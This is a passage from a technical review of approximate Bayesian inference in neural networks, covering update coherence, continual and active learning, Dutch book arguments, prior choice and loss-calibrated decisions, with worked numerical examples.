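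One test of consistent updating is to apply a method to all the data at once, apply it again in stages, and compare the results. A staged method can rarely carry the exact posterior forward. As *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) describes, it instead uses its latest approximation as the next prior, so any information that the approximation dropped is missing from then on.

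The effect can be calculated exactly in the two-weight regression used earlier to explain MFVI. Here, all 50 inputs are at $(1,1)$, which leaves the variances unchanged, and 25 outcomes are 0 and 25 are 1. The exact posterior predicts a mean of 0.495 at $(1,1)$ whatever the order of the observations, and so does MFVI fitted to all the data at once. If MFVI updates after every observation, it predicts 0.74 when the ones come last and 0.26 when they come first.

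MFVI reacts too strongly to each new outcome because, as before, it overstates the output variance on $(1,1)$ by a factor of about two. The 50th outcome ends up with 25.5 times the influence of the first, which is a simple form of forgetting. This would barely affect a test score. If the data come from one line and arrive in random order, the extra expected log loss is about 0.003 nats.

The other three methods also have weaknesses. The Laplace approximation describes the old data only near the old solution, so it becomes misleading once new data move the weights far away. In the idealised account of SGD given earlier, SWAG's approximate posterior keeps the same width when the dataset doubles, although the variance of a well-determined weight should halve. SGLD returns samples rather than a formula, so a user has to fit a density to them before using them as a prior.

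In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk and colleagues tested predictive coherence by drawing new data from the model's own predictions, updating the model on them, and comparing its test metrics before and after. Such data contain no information the model lacked, yet the methods could behave as if they had learned something, according to the paper's lay summary. MFVI does this in the two-weight regression, where 50 observations at $(1,1)$ reduce its output variance at $(1,-1)$ from the prior's 2 to 0.039, whatever the outcomes were.

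Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, point out that this test compares metrics and not the predictive distributions themselves. Two different distributions can have the same score. They propose an incoherence ratio that needs no test set. One simulates many batches from the model, updates on each, and records how far the prediction moves:

$$\Psi=\frac{\text{squared size of the average movement}}{\text{variance of the movements around that average}}.$$

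A coherent model's movements average out, so $\Psi$ is zero. At $\Psi=1$ the systematic drift is as large as the response to the data. The drift and the variance are distances between whole distributions, computed with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outcomes are.

On eight small tabular datasets, the ratio did not separate Bayesian from non-Bayesian methods. Ordinary logistic regression had a median below 0.01, about the same as the Laplace approximations. BART, a Bayesian method that averages many decision trees, had a median of 0.71 because the sampler it reruns at each update mixes poorly. CatBoost, a tree method with no posterior, had a median of 0.90. TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network, had the lowest log loss on seven of the eight datasets. However, its ratio was at least ten times that of the most detailed Laplace approximation on every classification dataset.

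Coherence depends on the dataset, the target and the size of the update, and $\Psi$ can only rank methods within one problem. The good result for Laplace therefore does not overturn the result of Pituk and colleagues.

### Tasks that depend on updating

In continual learning, a model learns from a stream of data without keeping all of it. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, define forgetting as a loss of self-consistency in a learner's predictions, and prove that a learner using exact Bayesian updating does not forget. The proof does not cover approximations. They observed forgetting in every deep learning setting they tried, although less forgetting did not always mean more efficient training.

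Tests of coherent belief updating separate forgetting from task performance, which can get worse even when exact inference forgets nothing. Suppose a model $\mathcal{N}(\theta,1)$ with a flat prior sees 10 observations averaging 0 from one task and then 1,000 averaging 2 from another. The posterior mean is 1.98 in either order, so nothing has been forgotten, but predictions on the first task are now about 2 nats worse than they were. They are worse because the model assumes that both tasks share one parameter. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* (2023) describes this problem in Bayesian neural networks, where data from a much larger new task can outweigh the prior that carries information from the old one.

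Active learning depends on coherence because the learner has to predict how its own predictions will change. A common objective, expected predictive information gain, measures how much a new label would reduce uncertainty about a target prediction. For an exact posterior, two formulas for it agree. Both subtract the expected entropy after the update, one from the entropy of the current prediction and the other from the entropy of the average future prediction. When a model is incoherent, the current and average future predictions differ, so the formulas do too.

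Suppose the target is the outcome at the input $(1,-1)$ in the two-weight regression, before any data are observed. The table gives the information gain, in nats, from one label at each of two inputs.

| Place to label | Exact posterior, either formula | MFVI, current entropy | MFVI, average future entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

With the current entropy, MFVI rates a useless label as highly as a useful one. With the average future entropy, it ranks them correctly.

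Reason and colleagues found the same difference in a larger linear regression, where each model started with 25 points and chose 100 more. MFVI acquired worse data than random choice when it used the current-entropy formula, but came within 0.008 nats of exact inference when it used the other formula. MFVI's poor choices on the naval engine data, described earlier, may have a similar cause, but in that experiment MFVI picked the points of highest variance, and the results do not separate the effect of incoherence from that of inaccurate variances.

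The researchers then tried eight approximate models on 1,000 artificial classification problems. The two formulas chose different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and the current-entropy formula did worse on average for every model. The loss from a disagreement depended on the model's accuracy and had no correlation with $\Psi$. An MFVI network and a network that reads the dataset as input were about equally incoherent, but the loss from a disagreement was 0.030 nats for the first and 0.0035 nats for the second. A coherence test can therefore indicate that decisions are at risk, but measuring the loss still requires held-out data.

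### Why these tasks can mislead

Farquhar proposes continual and active learning as tests of Bayesian approximations, but much of the thesis is about how badly the usual versions of these tests measure approximation quality.

Some continual learning benchmarks are too easy. Permuted MNIST makes each new task by scrambling the pixels of the digit images in a fixed random way, and Farquhar considers these tasks unrealistically different from one another. Other benchmarks split the digits into pairs and give the network a separate output layer for each pair. The network is given the pair, so it only has to distinguish two digits at a time, such as 0 and 1. These easier benchmarks hid the fact that Bayesian sequential updating fails to prevent severe forgetting when all the digits share one output layer.

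The difficulty with active learning is statistical bias, because a learner that picks informative points trains on an unrepresentative sample. If half of all inputs are easy, with a loss of 0.1, and half are hard, with a loss of 0.9, the true average loss is 0.5, but a training set that is 80% hard has an average of 0.74. The learner therefore optimises the wrong quantity. Overfitting biases the training loss downward, and Farquhar found that the two biases can cancel. A method with a better posterior may then look worse because it overfits less. Reweighting the chosen points removes the selection bias, and in some cases that bias is small enough for active learning to reveal real differences between methods. Farquhar also concedes that good behaviour on one such task does not guarantee it on another that looks similar.

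### Dutch books and axioms

People often defend Bayesian methods by arguing that rational belief has to be Bayesian. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. David Lewis extended the argument to agents who plan to update by some rule other than conditioning.

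An agent that bets on MFVI's predictions in the two-weight regression can be made to lose money in this way. Before any data, MFVI predicts $\mathcal{N}(0,3)$ for the outcome on $(1,-1)$, so the agent will pay a bookmaker 24.8 pence for a contract that pays £1 if the outcome is more than 2 away from zero. After 50 labels at $(1,1)$, MFVI predicts $\mathcal{N}(0,1.04)$, and the agent will sell the contract back for 5.0 pence. It has lost 19.8 pence, although the labels carry no information about the outcome on $(1,-1)$. Under the exact posterior, the price would have stayed at 24.8 pence.

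In the other argument, the physicists Richard Cox and Edwin Jaynes derived the rules of probability from requirements on degrees of plausibility. One requirement is that two valid ways of reaching a conclusion should give it the same plausibility.

Both arguments show that an agent who holds a prior and updates it exactly is consistent, but not that its beliefs are correct. If the model's likelihood is wrong, exact updating still protects the agent from Dutch books, but its predictions can be terrible.

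Farquhar objects that the arguments for Bayesian rationality divide reasoning into "rational" and "not rational" and put every approximation in the second group. They don't help someone choose between MFVI and SWAG for a real network, because all the available options fail and the arguments don't measure by how much.

Reason and colleagues partly answer this by measuring the size of the possible loss. If $D$ is the total variation distance between the current prediction and the average future one, a bookmaker who may not push the agent into debt can extract at most a fraction $D/(1+D)$ of the agent's wealth. For the MFVI example $D$ is 0.25, so the limit is a fifth. This gives a scale instead of a yes-or-no result, but the scale is a poor way to choose a method, because a model that ignores all data never changes its predictions and so has $D=0$, which means no bookmaker can exploit it.

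### Whose prior?

The arguments also require the prior to be the agent's own. In the blog post *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gelada and Buckman object that nobody knows the real distribution of classification tasks, and that researchers use an arbitrary prior over weights instead, then treat the resulting uncertainty as meaningful.

They build the objection on a known fact: a large network can fit its training images perfectly even when some of the data have the wrong labels. Let $f^*$ be the true function and $f_\theta$ a network trained on the correct data plus some wrongly labelled images. Both fit the correct data, so both have likelihood 1, and

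$$\frac{p(f^*\mid\mathcal{D})}{p(f_\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}=\frac{p(f^*)}{p(f_\theta)}.$$

If the prior gives the two functions similar probability, so does the posterior, however many correctly labeled images are in the training data. Gelada and Buckman call such a prior generalization-agnostic. They suspect that Gaussian priors over weights are of this kind, because they give similar density to nearby weights and training moves weights only slightly, whether the labels are right or wrong. They speculate that, if so, Bayesian networks might work in practice only because their approximations are far from the true posterior.

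Wilson and Izmailov replied in a 2020 paper on generalisation. According to a summary in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), they argued that how a model generalises is determined by which datasets it can produce and how probable each one is under the prior. A flexible network can produce randomly labelled data, but a simple Gaussian over weights, passed through the architecture, can still make such data very improbable. If the prior makes $f^*$ a thousand times as probable as $f_\theta$, the posterior keeps those odds.

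The reply is stronger on this point. Two functions with similar density at nearby weights need not have similar probability, because a function's probability is the total density over every setting of the weights that computes it. In Chris Mingard's experiments, described earlier, random weights did favour simple functions with low error. But favouring simple functions is not enough, because the ResNet-20 networks that put nearly every photograph in the same few classes are simple too.

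The reply also does not show that the prior represents anyone's beliefs. The Dutch book argument applies to people who would accept bets based on their prior, but a researcher who learned that a prior put most photographs in one class would normally change the prior instead.

Wilson argues in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* that the Bayesian approach is distinguished by averaging over many settings of the weights instead of optimising one, not by the prior or Bayes' rule. This is a reasonable motive for averaging when many settings fit the data well. However, the rationality arguments are about priors and Bayes' rule, so they do not support Wilson's case, which has to be tested by experiment.

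### Fitting the approximation to the decision

If the aim is good decisions, one can build the decision into the approximation. Simon Lacoste-Julien and colleagues proposed this in 2011 under the name loss-calibrated inference, and Adam Cobb and colleagues applied it to Bayesian neural networks in 2018. Let $u(w,a)$ be the utility, a positive number, of taking action $a$ when the weights are $w$. Jensen's inequality gives

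$$\log\int u(w,a)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_q[\log u(w,a)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\big).$$

The left side is the logarithm of the action's expected utility. One maximises the right side over both $q$ and $a$. Variational inference already minimises the KL term, and the utility term shifts $q$ towards weights that matter for the action.

A medical example shows that a more faithful posterior approximation does not always lead to better decisions. A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of 1 and leaving an ill one untreated incurs a loss of 10, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of illness is above 1/11, or 0.091. The exact posterior puts probability 0.85 on an illness rate of 0.02 and 0.15 on a rate of 0.6. We assume the model is correct and compare two approximations that change only these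 weights.

| | Probability on the 0.6 rate | Predicted probability of illness | KL divergence from the exact posterior | Expected excess log loss | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.15 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 | treat | 0.89 |
| Approximation A | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.027 | do not treat | 1.07 |
| Approximation B | 0.50 | 0.310 | 0.34 | 0.116 | treat | 0.89 |

A is closer than B to the exact posterior in both weights and predictions, and its log loss is better. But A leads to the wrong decision because its small error puts its prediction on the wrong side of the threshold. B's error is much larger but leaves its prediction on the correct side.

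B's success does not carry over to other decisions. If the loss from an untreated illness were 4 instead of 10, the threshold for treatment would be 0.2. The exact posterior and A would both lead to no treatment, but B would lead to treatment, with an expected loss of 0.89 instead of 0.43. Predictively oriented posteriors have the same limitation, as do approximations tuned for held-out likelihood, which can give far too wide an interval for a slope.

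Loss calibration also can't make up for a family of distributions that is too restricted. Let the utility be 10 minus the cost, and suppose $q$ can put probability on only one of the two illness rates. The best $q$ then puts all its probability on 0.02, and the bound is 2.12 for not treating and 2.04 for treating, so the doctor wrongly decides not to treat. With an unrestricted $q$, the bound is exact for each action and the doctor treats.
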